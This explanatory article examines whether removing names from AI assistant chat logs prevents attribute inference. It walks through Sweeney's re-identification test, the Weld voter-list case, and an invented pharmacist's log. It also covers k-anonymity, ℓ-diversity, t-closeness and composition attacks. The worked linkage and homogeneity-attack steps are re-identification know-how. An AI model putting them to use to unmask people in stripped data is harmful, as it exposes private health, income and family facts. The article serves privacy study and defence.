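# Does removing names and other direct identifiers from AI chat logs stop attribute inference? Sweeney's re-identification test applied to assistant data

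## What a chat log contains and what "de-identified" claims

A chat log is the record that the operator of an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, keeps of one person's use of it. Many logs are shared outside the team that runs the assistant. Before sharing a log, someone usually removes the names, email addresses and account numbers. A log with only these details removed is a stripped log. It is commonly called "de-identified" and assumed to be safe to hold, study or hand over. How safe it is depends on what else the log contains, who reads it and what the reader wants to know.

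### What the operator keeps

OpenAI collects more than the typed conversation. Its *US privacy policy* (2026) lists account fields (name, contact details, date of birth, payment information) and everything the user enters or uploads, including files, images, audio, video and data from connected services. The company also collects the user's IP address, browser type, the date and time of each request, time zone, device name and identifiers, and a rough location, or a GPS position if the user allows it. For Free and Go users, it also collects a history of the ads they viewed. Users who connect their phone's contacts upload their address book, including entries for people who have never used ChatGPT.

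Google collects more from the user's device. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it collects recordings from Gemini Live (the spoken mode, with any video or screen the user shares), call and message logs, the names of installed apps and smart home devices, and chat summaries and "personalized insights" that Gemini generates. OpenAI's counterpart to these summaries is Memories, notes about the user that ChatGPT carries from one chat to the next. Such summaries are already profiles of the user, and deleting the name leaves the rest of the profile intact.

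A log can also include tool calls, which are the instructions an assistant sends to an outside program and the answers that come back. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) covers data from multi-step tasks and connected apps. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes wording under which Claude may send inputs, outputs and instructions to a third-party service and retrieve content from it. So a log can contain a calendar entry or an email that the user never typed into the chat.

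OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then has 30 days to remove it. Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, and Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user has allowed training on it. But Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, because the reviewed copies are no longer connected to the account. OpenAI makes a similar exception for content it has already de-identified for model improvement. These copies can therefore outlast the originals, and users have no way to delete them.

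*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the best count of what people write. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and had a language model sort 1.24 million user messages. It flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Of the flagged messages, 25% concerned jobs and education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mental state and mood, and 11% location. Personal identifiers (2.0%) and account credentials (1.9%), the natural targets of stripping, together made up about one flagged message in 26. That figure is rough because each message got a single category, and a message about a job can also contain a name. Still, most of what people disclose is information that stripping does not remove.

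### Who reads it, and after what treatment

The first outside readers are usually contractors. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for service providers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT prompts, including sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), contract workers who review chats for Meta said that users type their real names into the conversation.

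Researchers also receive logs, sometimes as public datasets. Litigants receive them too, and Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* covers the largest known case. Zaman and Garimella list advertising among the uses for which companies now prepare logs. OpenAI personalises ads for its Free and Go users and shares "limited information" with marketing partners, while Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and Anthropic describes Claude as ad-free.

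Companies use similar terms for what they do to a log before these people see it, but the steps differ. Google "disconnects" chats from the account before service providers get them, which by itself does not remove a name from the text. OpenAI did somewhat more with the chats it used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It separated them from user accounts, then ran a third-party filter that removed certain categories of identifying information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). All four Canadian regulators in the investigation accepted the practice as proportionate, but three still found that these steps could not ensure that sensitive information stayed out of the training chats, and that OpenAI should have asked for express consent.

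"De-identified" can refer to a process or to its result. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines de-identification as any process that removes the association between identifying data and a person. Its glossary defines de-identified *information* as records from which nobody could reasonably expect to identify an individual. A company can truthfully report that it carried out the process even if the resulting records don't meet the glossary's definition.

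### A pharmacist's log

An invented user makes the terms easier to pin down. She is a hospital pharmacist in Calderwick, an equally invented British town of 60,000, and the mother of twins. Over eight months she sends an assistant about 200 messages. The operator strips her log, putting the label NAME wherever a person's name stood. Five of the messages now read:

- 3 February, 06:12: "make this polite for the ward managers: aseptic unit shut thursday for a filter change, chemo orders to pharmacy by noon weds. sign off NAME"
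- 11 March, 21:40: "twins are 5 on saturday and one of them only eats beige food. party tea ideas that aren't all nuggets? no gelatine"
- 20 April, 22:55: "need tuesday mornings off for the next 12 weeks. short email to NAME asking, without saying what it's for"
- 18 June, 12:31: "letter to the council about the 14 bus. Calderwick has 60,000 people and one hospital and they want to cut the only bus that stops there"
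- 13 September, 20:05: "if I go down to four days at the top of band 7 what happens to my pension"

Her name, email address and account number are all gone from the log. Each was a **direct identifier**, a detail that points to one person by itself.

Removing direct identifiers leaves the town, the job and the twins' birthday, because many people share each of them. These are **quasi-identifiers**, details that are harmless individually but can single someone out in combination. Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) estimated that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth is likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. There is no fixed list of quasi-identifiers. According to *Measuring Risk*, a chapter of an online guide to disclosure control, any variable in a dataset could serve as one.

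A **sensitive attribute** is a fact an observer should not learn. Here it might be what happens on Tuesday mornings, her income, or her religion if that is why she avoids gelatine, though she could also be vegetarian. What counts as sensitive varies with country and context. A fact can also be both sensitive and identifying, such as a rare diagnosis that is private and narrows the possible matches to a handful of people.

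**Auxiliary information** is anything the observer knows or can look up outside the log, such as the hospital's staff page, a neighbour's memory of a joint birthday party, or the public pay scale on which "band 7" is a grade. In an example from Garfinkel and colleagues, a hospital removes names and patient numbers from a file of test results but keeps the room and time of each visit. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can put the names back. Garfinkel and colleagues advise against using the word "anonymization" at all, because the publisher cannot know whether such a list exists.

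### Three kinds of disclosure

Statistical offices have released records about individuals for decades. Statistical disclosure control, the field that tries to make those releases safe, distinguishes three ways they can go wrong.

Identity disclosure happens when someone links a record to a known person. For example, a ward manager who remembers the email about the filter change and sees it in the log knows whose record it is.

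Attribute disclosure happens when someone learns a new fact about a particular person from the data. It often follows from identity disclosure but can happen without it. *Measuring Risk* gives the example of a hospital that publishes data in which every female patient aged 56 to 60 has cancer. Anyone who knows that a 58-year-old woman next door is in the data can learn that she has cancer without working out which row is hers.

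Inferential disclosure happens when released data let someone guess a fact about a person more accurately, but not with certainty. For example, a model fitted to released survey data might predict a respondent's income from job, age and district much better than an outsider could before the release.

Disclosure control mostly sets aside the third kind of disclosure. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed* states that the techniques are not meant to prevent it, and *Measuring Risk* gives two reasons. Agencies release such data so that researchers can draw inferences, and those inferences concern groups, so they usually predict any one individual badly. This argument seems fair for a survey row with a dozen columns, but it is much weaker for 200 messages by one person, because the reader can draw inferences from that person's own words rather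 than from a pattern fitted across thousands of strangers.

The boundary between identity, attribute and inferential disclosure is also not firm. Garfinkel and colleagues cite work showing that all three share one mathematical form, in which identity and attribute disclosure are cases of inferential disclosure with high confidence. On that view, setting inferential disclosure aside means tolerating guesses up to some unspecified level of confidence.

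### Two questions, and what "prevents" has to mean

The risk from a log stripped of direct identifiers depends on what a reader can learn about the unnamed author (Question A) and whether the reader can identify the author by name (Question B).

Removing names bears directly on B only. Without a name in the text, the reader has to go and find one. The gelatine, the pay band and the Tuesday mornings are all still there for question A. (A first name does hint at sex and often at ethnicity, so deleting it costs the reader of A a little, but only a little.)

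Either question can be answered without the other. An advertiser who can reach a device through a cookie cares only about A and doesn't need the pharmacist's name. The ward manager who recognises the email has answered B without inferring anything. But answering one question can also help with the other. Each answer to A provides another detail to search with when trying to answer B, and an answer to B links everything the log reveals to the pharmacist.

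Operators' promises tend to concern re-identification. OpenAI promises not to re-identify information it has de-identified, unless the law requires it. Its commitment on attribute inference is narrower and covers only the processing of *sensitive* data to infer characteristics about users. The same policy lists estimating a user's age as one of its uses of personal data.

Attribute inference means estimating a personal attribute that the author never stated. Removing direct identifiers from a chat log prevents it only if an observer who reads the log can guess no better than one who has only population figures. This baseline is needed because some guesses are right by chance, and a coin toss gets a person's sex right about half the time. Ruling out certainty is not enough, since an insurer or a stalker can act on a guess that is 80% likely to be right. If the log improves on the guess from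 population figures, removing identifiers may have reduced inference but has not prevented it.

Zaman and Garimella's results on gender show how the comparison works. After they removed messages in which users stated their demographics outright, 697 men and 360 women remained. Guessing "man" every time is right for 66% of these users but identifies no women. The researchers score guesses by weighted F1, which combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) and recall (the share of targets found) for each gender, then averages the results by group size. The constant guess scores 0.79 for men and 0 for women, for a weighted average of 0.52. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.76 from the remaining messages. Its recall figures imply roughly 800 correct answers, including about 180 of the women. One correct answer could be luck, but the model got about 100 more right than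 the constant guess did by using information in the logs.

Question B has the same kind of baseline: the chance that a name picked at random from everyone who could have written the log is the author's. For an observer who knows only that the author lives in Calderwick, that chance is 1 in 60,000.

The right population figures depend on what the observer already knew. Garfinkel and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if the person's own data improved it, not if it follows from general knowledge of the population. Suppose 70% of hospital pharmacists are women. A stranger who reads the February message and guesses "woman" has moved from about 50% to 70%, and that gain came from the log because the log revealed the occupation. A colleague who already knew the occupation started at 70%. Likewise, a colleague who knows her grade learns nothing about her salary from the September message,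 but a stranger can use the message to look it up.

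## Counting how many people fit the visible details

Each further detail in the pharmacist's log cuts the 60,000 candidates that her town alone leaves. The people who remain, meaning everyone who fits everything visible in the record, are her **anonymity set**. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, made the size of that set the basis of a test for stripped records. It has four steps:

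1. Pick out the details in the record that an outsider could also find somewhere else.
2. Count the people in the whole population who share that exact combination.
3. Find a list that shows the same details next to names.
4. If only one person fits, attach the name. If four people fit, picking one of them has a 25% chance of being right.

Step 2 needs only population figures, so whoever holds a log can do it before releasing anything. Most of the later disputes concern step 3.

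### Governor Weld and the voter list

In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a college graduation and spent the night in the hospital. The record of his stay was in a dataset that the state's Group Insurance Commission gave to researchers. The commission had deleted the names but kept each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and Weld assured the public that this protected patients' privacy.

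Sweeney knew that Weld lived in Cambridge, and for $20 she bought the city's voter list, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of every voter. According to the best-known account, by the law professor Paul Ohm, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney then sent Weld's medical records to his office, according to the same account, which Barth-Jones (2012) quotes in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*.

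The match was unsurprising. Sweeney pointed out that two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 possible combinations, while the list held only 54,805 voters. With more than six combinations per voter, most voters should have a unique one.

She then used 1990 census figures to estimate how many Americans could be identified in the same way. ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough for an estimated 87%, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share fell to 53%, and with the county, to 18%.

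### The arithmetic of being alone

A short formula gives a rough version of these estimates. Suppose n people live in an area and B combinations of sex and birth date exist, all equally likely. Take one resident. Each of the other n − 1 people has a 1/B chance of sharing her combination, and so a 1 − 1/B chance of missing it. The chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − 1/B)^(n − 1) ≈ exp(−n/B)

The approximation is close when B is large. Because the same reasoning applies to every resident, exp(−n/B) is also the expected share of residents who are unique, and it depends only on the ratio of people to combinations.

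*Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, a post on John D. Cook's website, puts numbers in. Two sexes and 78 years of birthdays give B = 56,940. The average ZIP code area has 9,330 people, so the formula gives 85%, and ten simulated towns came out between 84.3% and 85.7%. (A further 14% of residents would share their combination with exactly one other person.)

But the typical person lives in a ZIP code with more than the average 9,330 residents, because populous ZIP codes account for a larger share of the population. With n = 25,000, the formula gives 64%.

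The formula also underestimates how many residents share a combination, because it assumes they are spread evenly when they actually cluster by age. Barth-Jones estimated from the actual ages of Cambridge's 88,000 adults that 51% were unique by birth date, sex and ZIP code. Spreading the same adults evenly over Sweeney's 365,000 combinations would give 79%. Much of the difference comes from students. Weld's ZIP code contained about a thousand 20-year-old men, and only about 6% of them had a birthday that none of the others shared.

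Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, avoided most of this problem. He took the 2000 census counts of males and females at each single year of age in 33,233 ZIP code areas and applied the exact formula within each small group. He had to assume only that births are spread evenly over the days of the year, which is nearly true. He found that 63% of the population was unique by ZIP code, sex and date of birth. For 1990, he found 61%, compared with Sweeney's 87%.

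Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. A comment under the simulation post points to the likely explanation in Sweeney's own description. She split each ZIP code's residents into eight age groups and counted everyone in a group as likely to be unique if the group had no more people than combinations, and no one in it otherwise.

That rule counts too many people in groups at or just below the limit and too few in groups just above it. If a group has exactly as many people as combinations (n = B), an even spread would give only about 37% of them, or exp(−1), a combination no one else shares, but the rule counts them all. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24 and 4,380 combinations, so Sweeney counted none of them, though about a third would be unique under an even spread.

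Most ZIP codes are small enough that the overcount outweighs the undercount. Counties are larger, so more of their age groups exceed the limit and the two errors partly cancel, which would explain why Golle's county figure (14.8%) is close to Sweeney's 18%. Sweeney later described her 87% figure for ZIP codes as an upper bound, and Golle's 63% is the better estimate.

People who aren't unique can still be at risk. Golle found that 43.6% of Americans share their county, sex and full date of birth with at most four other people. Coarser detail helps. When the full date of birth is replaced with the year, the share of people with a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth information drops from 63% to 0.2%, and the median person under 50 shares that combination with about 200 others.

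### When the match is wrong

All of these figures describe uniqueness in the population. Sweeney's match showed that Weld was unique in a voter list, which Barth-Jones objected is not the same thing. About 99,000 people lived in Cambridge at the time, and the list covered roughly 55% of them. Anyone not on the list could not be identified this way. An unlisted man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could also have been the patient in the hospital record, and Weld would still have been the only match on the list.

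Barth-Jones started with the 174 men aged 50 counted by the 2000 census in Weld's ZIP code. The chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about exp(−174/365), or 62%, and with 150 men it is 66%. A researcher with only the voter list therefore had about a one in three chance of being wrong. In his view, Weld was identifiable because newspapers had reported the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis, and the voter list added nothing essential.

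The principle is right, but the one-in-three figure looks too high. The calculation counts all 174 men as possible matches, although the list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimates elsewhere in the same paper that 35% of the city's adults were unlisted. If that held for men of 50, about 61 possible matches remained, and the chance that Weld was unique was exp(−61/365), or about 85%.

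Checking such matches against people's real identities is a better way to find out how often they fail. Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) did this in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, partly in answer to Barth-Jones. The Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' DNA and medical histories online without their names. Of the 1,130 profiles public in September 2011, 579 gave a full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The researchers looked for these people on a public records website and in a voter file they estimated was 72% complete. They also searched the volunteers' uploaded files, because some compressed DNA files had the owner's name in the file name.

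They submitted 241 names, for 42% of the 579 profiles. Project staff scored 84% of the names as correct, about 200 people, or up to 97% if nicknames count. The voter file alone, though incomplete, produced unique matches for 130 profiles, fewer than a quarter of the total, and 121 of those matches were right. More than half of the population may be unique on the visible details, but an attacker can name fewer people than that in practice, because doing so also requires a list with the right person at the right address. Several matches probably failed because people had moved.

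Other attackers have been less successful. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the UK's Office for National Statistics in which staff tried to find people in outputs from the 2021 census. They made 81 claims, mostly about family and friends, and 40 were correct, so a claimed match is weak evidence until someone verifies it.

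A company can also use Barth-Jones's objection as a legal argument, claiming that if nobody can be sure of a match, an incomplete dataset leaves everyone in it with plausible deniability. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, replied that an attacker can calculate how likely a match is to be correct. Their model first estimates from a sample how common each value of each attribute is, then how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. It uses these results to estimate p, the probability that a random person has a given combination of values.

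In a population of n, the expected number of other people who fit is about np. The chance that the person is unique is about exp(−np), the same expression as before with p in place of 1/B. The chance that a match is correct is higher, about (1 − exp(−np))/np, because an attacker who picks one of two fitting people is still right half the time.

The model gives a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that the match was correct. Barth-Jones estimated the chance that he was unique at 62 to 66%, so the two sides nearly agree on the facts of the case. They disagree about what an attacker can do next. If the hospital data had also included Weld's number of children (five), the chance of a correct match would have risen to 99.8%.

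Rocher and colleagues also tested the model on US census records after training it on 1% of them. When it rated a record as more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. An attacker can therefore discard the doubtful matches and keep the good ones, and the people in the good matches can no longer plausibly deny that the records are theirs. The calculation assumes every detail is accurate and current, so it doesn't account for outdated addresses like those that spoiled matches in the genome test.

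Their most quoted result is that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract extends this figure to Americans in general. Eight months of chat could easily contain 15 attributes, though seldom in the standardized form of census fields.

Population size matters as much as the number of attributes. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the example of a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, and predicts that it would identify only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. A test on a few hundred volunteers can therefore badly overstate how well a method would work on a country's population.

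### Counting pharmacists in Calderwick

The count works with any details that appear both in the stripped record and next to a name in another source, such as a job, a town and a pair of twins. It doesn't require birth dates or postcodes. Sweeney told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that the identifying combination "does not have to be demographics".

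The rates below are round figures for illustration. The first comes from the United States and is used here on the assumption that Britain has about as many pharmacists per head.

| Detail | Assumed rate | People expected to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Calderwick | | 60,000 |
| Is a pharmacist | 330,000 in 340 million | 58 |
| Is a woman | 60% | 35 |
| Has twins | 3% | 1 |

The 1 in the last row is an average over many towns like this one, so it doesn't mean that only one person fits. We know the author exists, and on these rates the expected number of *other* women who fit is also about 1. The chance that she is unique is therefore exp(−1), or 37%, and a woman picked at random from those who fit would be the author about 63% of the time. For her to be 95% likely to be unique, the expected number of others would have to fall to about 0.05.

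The inputs need checking against the log as well as against statistics. None of the five messages contains the word "pharmacist". A reader infers it from the aseptic unit, the chemotherapy orders and the pay band, but a senior pharmacy technician might have written the same things. The messages don't give the author's sex either. A reader who wrongly guesses "woman" excludes the real author, so a cautious reader keeps all 58 people and estimates that 1.7 people fit instead of 1.

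The twin rate is also easy to get wrong. About 3% of babies are twins, but each pair comes from one delivery, so only about 1.5% of deliveries produce twins. A mother who has given birth twice has a roughly 3% chance of having had twins. Pharmacists without children lower the share of all pharmacists who have twins.

The table makes too little use of the twins' date of birth, which narrows the candidates most, as Weld's did. The message of 11 March says that the twins turn five on Saturday, which gives the exact date. Suppose 600 babies are born in Calderwick each year. At a twin rate of 1.5%, that makes nine pairs of twins a year, so the expected number of other local families with twins born on that day is 9/365, or about 0.025. The family is then about 98% likely to be the only match in town, even before the reader considers the job.

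Step 3 remains. No public list gives the birthdays of Calderwick's twins, but a parent who came to the party has that information, and a stranger who finds a photograph of the cake online may have it too.

### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying national rates assumes that the details are independent, meaning that pharmacists are as common in Calderwick as elsewhere and that twins are as common among pharmacists as among other people. Often this is false. The correct calculation multiplies each time by the rate among the people still left:

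P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Multiplying a town's population by the national rate for a job can give the wrong count. If a quarter of pharmacists work in hospitals, a town of 60,000 like Calderwick would have about 15 hospital pharmacists at the national rate. But Calderwick has a hospital, and many towns its size do not. If that hospital also serves the surrounding villages and employs 40 pharmacists, the estimate is too low by a factor of nearly three. A reader who finds the hospital's staff page can count the pharmacists directly.

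*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post that mentions both autism and social anxiety. About 50% of autistic people have social anxiety, compared with 10% of people in general, so using the general rate makes the estimated number of people who fit the post five times too small.

When details seldom occur together, the opposite error makes the author look safer than she is. Sweeney describes a Chicago ZIP code, 60602, that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. An estimate based on the national share of people under 65 would have put most of its residents in that group. This error is more dangerous for someone deciding whether to release a log, because the average hides the people who are exposed.

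Language models can now estimate this count from raw text. In BRANCH, a method built by Zheng and colleagues, a model orders the disclosed details, decides which depend on which, estimates the rate of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies the rates. The test set included 40 real conversations with ChatGPT. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, BRANCH came within a factor of five of human annotators' counts for 73% of the texts. The same model reasoning step by step without that structure did so for 59%, and in one case it estimated 2.5 million people when the annotators' answer was 1. About a quarter of the errors in unstructured reasoning came from ignoring how the details depend on each other.

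An answer of 1 here means that somebody who already knows a person with those details would recognise them, as the ward manager would from the February email. Strangers on the internet might still be unable to name the author.

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) applied a simplified version of Sweeney's test to 166 chatbot queries in which users disclosed something about themselves. An automatic detector found no names, emails, companies or locations in some of these queries, so a filter that looks only for such items would have left them unchanged. Li and colleagues accept that assuming the details are independent often underestimates how many people match, and they regard this as erring on the side of caution. A more serious weakness, which they also acknowledge, is that the rates come from a model's memory and nobody has calibrated them against real population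 statistics. The results are good enough to rank queries by risk but too rough to certify any of them as safe.

### What the size of the set leaves out

Even an accurate count measures only how easily the author could be named (question B), and it puts no limit on what a reader can learn about them. Suppose the operator deletes Calderwick and the twins from the log as well as the names. The anonymity set grows from a handful of people to thousands of hospital staff across Britain, but a reader still sees the pay band and the Tuesday mornings. A rule about set size, such as k-anonymity (every record must share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others), therefore does not by itself control what the text reveals.

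## Grouping records, and how attributes still leak

Sweeney's count finds the exposed records but doesn't protect them. In 1998, she and Pierangela Samarati, a computer scientist then at SRI International, turned the count into a rule for releasing tables. They called it k-anonymity in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*. The rule requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a released table to match at least k people, where the publisher chooses k.

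A publisher can't check this directly, because nobody has every list that a reader might use. Samarati and Sweeney therefore proposed a test that uses only the table, in which each combination of values must appear at least k times. If each person has one row, at least k people in the outside world share each combination, since the outside world includes everyone in the table. A reader who links the table to a voter list finds at least k rows that fit any one voter, and a random pick among them is right at most 1/k of the time. Sweeney (2002) described this as a guarantee that holds even when a reader links the records directly to outside information.

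The publisher gets there in three steps:

1. Choose the quasi-identifiers.
2. Generalise them by replacing exact values with vaguer ones that are still true. "Divorced" becomes "once married", and a ZIP code loses its last digit.
3. Suppress whatever still stands out, by leaving out a value or a whole row.

The method depends on step 1, which Samarati and Sweeney admitted a publisher can get wrong. There are too many pharmacy records, membership lists and other half-private sources for anyone to anticipate every link. They left that problem to policies, laws and contracts, and assumed from there on that the publisher had chosen correctly.

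### A staff file worked to k = 3

Suppose the hospital in Calderwick wants to give researchers its occupational health file, which covers ten staff, including the pharmacist. The hospital has already deleted the names. Job and age are the quasi-identifiers, because colleagues know both. Each person's medical condition is the sensitive attribute, and the researchers need it unchanged.

| Row | Job and age in the file | Job and age as released | Condition |
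|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pharmacist, 38 | Pharmacy, 30–39 | Depression |
| 2 | Pharmacist, 31 | Pharmacy, 30–39 | Depression |
| 3 | Pharmacy technician, 35 | Pharmacy, 30–39 | Depression |
| 4 | Ward nurse, 44 | Nursing, 40–59 | Asthma |
| 5 | Ward nurse, 52 | Nursing, 40–59 | Diabetes |
| 6 | Theatre nurse, 47 | Nursing, 40–59 | Migraine |
| 7 | Porter, 23 | Support, 20–29 | Back injury |
| 8 | Porter, 29 | Support, 20–29 | Alcohol dependence |
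| 9 | Cook, 26 | Support, 20–29 | Alcohol dependence |
| 10 | Chaplain, 63 | Row suppressed | Not released |

In the original file, every combination of job and age is unique. Replacing jobs with departments and ages with ranges produces three groups of three. The chaplain fits none of them, and keeping that row would make another group much vaguer, so the hospital leaves it out. The nine remaining rows are 3-anonymous. A colleague who knows that the pharmacist is 38 finds three rows that could be hers and has a one in three chance of picking the right one.

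But the colleague doesn't need to know which row is the pharmacist's, because all three show depression. The release prevents identity disclosure, as promised, but still reveals her condition with certainty.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack, and their rough calculation suggests it would often work. In their example, 60,000 records are divided into 12,000 groups of five, and the sensitive column has three equally common values, unrelated to the other columns. The probability that the other four people in a group all match the first is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. About 148 groups would therefore have a single value, exposing about 740 people. Uniform groups are more common when the data are uneven. If one value covered 80% of the records, about a third of the groups would contain only that value, although the most common value is often the least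 embarrassing.

The attack works only if the reader knows that the target is in the table. That was easy to know with the Massachusetts hospital data, which covered state employees, but it is harder with a file of staff referrals. A colleague who wrongly believes that the pharmacist was referred would wrongly conclude that she has depression, and that conclusion could still harm her.

The support group has two conditions in it, and outside knowledge can reduce them to one. A neighbour who sees the 29-year-old porter play rugby every Saturday will doubt the back injury, which leaves alcohol dependence. Machanavajjhala and colleagues derived a formula for such **background-knowledge attacks**. In simplified form, a reader's belief that the target has condition s is

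n(s) × w(s) / Σ n(s′) × w(s′)

Here n(s) is the number of records in the group with condition s, w(s) is how likely the condition is for the target compared with the group's members overall, and the sum runs over all the conditions in the group. A reader with no outside knowledge sets every weight to 1 and gets the plain share, which is 2/3 for alcohol dependence. If rugby makes a back injury a tenth as likely, the reader's belief in alcohol dependence rises to 2/2.1, or about 95%. The publisher controls the counts but can't know the weights.

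### Requiring variety in each group

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed to fix this by adding a condition on the sensitive column. A table has **ℓ-diversity** if every group contains at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values. Two common versions make the phrase exact:

- **Distinct ℓ-diversity** requires at least ℓ different values in each group.
- **Entropy ℓ-diversity** requires −Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ in each group, where p(s) is the share of the group's records with value s.

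The left-hand side of the second condition is the group's entropy, which measures how evenly its records are spread over the values. A group with exactly ℓ equally common values just passes. The support group has two values with shares of 1/3 and 2/3, so its entropy is 0.64, below log 2 = 0.69. The group therefore satisfies distinct 2-diversity but not entropy 2-diversity.

The pharmacy group fails both. The hospital could merge it with the nurses into one group labelled "clinical staff, 30–59", which contains three cases of depression and one each of asthma, diabetes and migraine. The entropy of the merged group is 1.24, which is above the threshold even for ℓ = 3 (log 3 = 1.10). A colleague looking for the pharmacist would now put the chance that she has depression at 50% instead of 100%. To be certain, the colleague would have to know that she has none of the other three conditions.

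This improvement also means that researchers can no longer see that every case of depression among clinical staff was in the pharmacy, which was probably the most useful finding in the file.

A year later, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, showed two ways in which a reader can still learn too much from a diverse group. One is the **skewness attack**. In their example, 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as a two-valued column allows, yet each member's apparent chance of being positive rises from 1% to 50%. Entropy also doesn't reflect which value is more common. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same entropy as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, although each member's apparent chance of being positive is 98% in the first group and 2% in the second.

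The other is the **similarity attack**. If the three diagnoses in the original pharmacy group were depression, anxiety and an eating disorder, the group would pass both versions of 3-diversity, but the colleague would still learn that the pharmacist has a mental illness.

Li and colleagues tested how often this happens in US census data on 30,162 people, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. They sorted the 14 occupations into three classes of similar jobs, then generated all 21 tables that met entropy 2-diversity with no unnecessary generalisation. In 13 of the tables, at least one group contained only jobs from one class, and one table revealed the class of 916 people.

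### Keeping each group close to the whole table

Their alternative, **t-closeness**, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in every group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table, Q. Li and colleagues accept that readers will learn Q, because publishing the table reveals it. The rule limits only what a reader learns beyond Q by finding the target's group. Using Q as the starting point is similar to judging attribute inference from a log against the population baseline.

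When the values have no natural order, the distance is the share of the group's records that would have to change value for P to match Q:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|

Depression makes up 3/9 of the released staff file and all of the pharmacy group. Two-thirds of that group's records would need a different condition to match the whole file, so its distance is 0.67. Merging pharmacy with nursing reduces the distance to 0.33. Merging groups never increases the largest distance, so a publisher can reach any t by merging far enough. At t = 0, readers can't infer anything about the condition from job and age, and researchers can't learn how they are related.

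For values with an order, such as salaries, Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which also counts how far each share has to move. For example, nine people earn 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000, and one group contains the three lowest earners. The calculation goes up the salary scale, keeping a running total of the group's share minus the table's share. The total is 2/9 after the lowest salary, then 4/9, 6/9, 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. These sum to 3, and dividing by the eight steps between the lowest and highest salary gives 0.375. A group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 has a distance of only 0.167. The simpler formula would give 0.67 for both groups, although only the first shows that its members are badly paid. With t set at 0.2, the first group fails and the second passes.

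It is hard to say what a given value of t means for a person in the table. Li and colleagues point out that a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 40% to 50% both count as a distance of 0.1. Yet the first rise makes a diagnosis eleven times as likely. Their rule also does not address identity disclosure, so they suggest using it with k-anonymity.

### A second release

All of these rules apply to one table at a time. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) examines what happens when two organisations independently publish tables about some of the same people.

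In their example, an employer knows that a woman is 28 and has visited two hospitals in the same city. In the first hospital's 4-anonymous table, her group contains one case of AIDS, one of heart disease and two viral infections. In the second hospital's 6-anonymous table, her group contains one case of AIDS, one of flu, two of tuberculosis and two of cancer. The employer would put her chance of having AIDS at 1 in 4 from the first table alone, or 1 in 6 from the second. But AIDS is the only condition in both groups, so if she went to both hospitals for the same illness, the employer can infer that she has AIDS.

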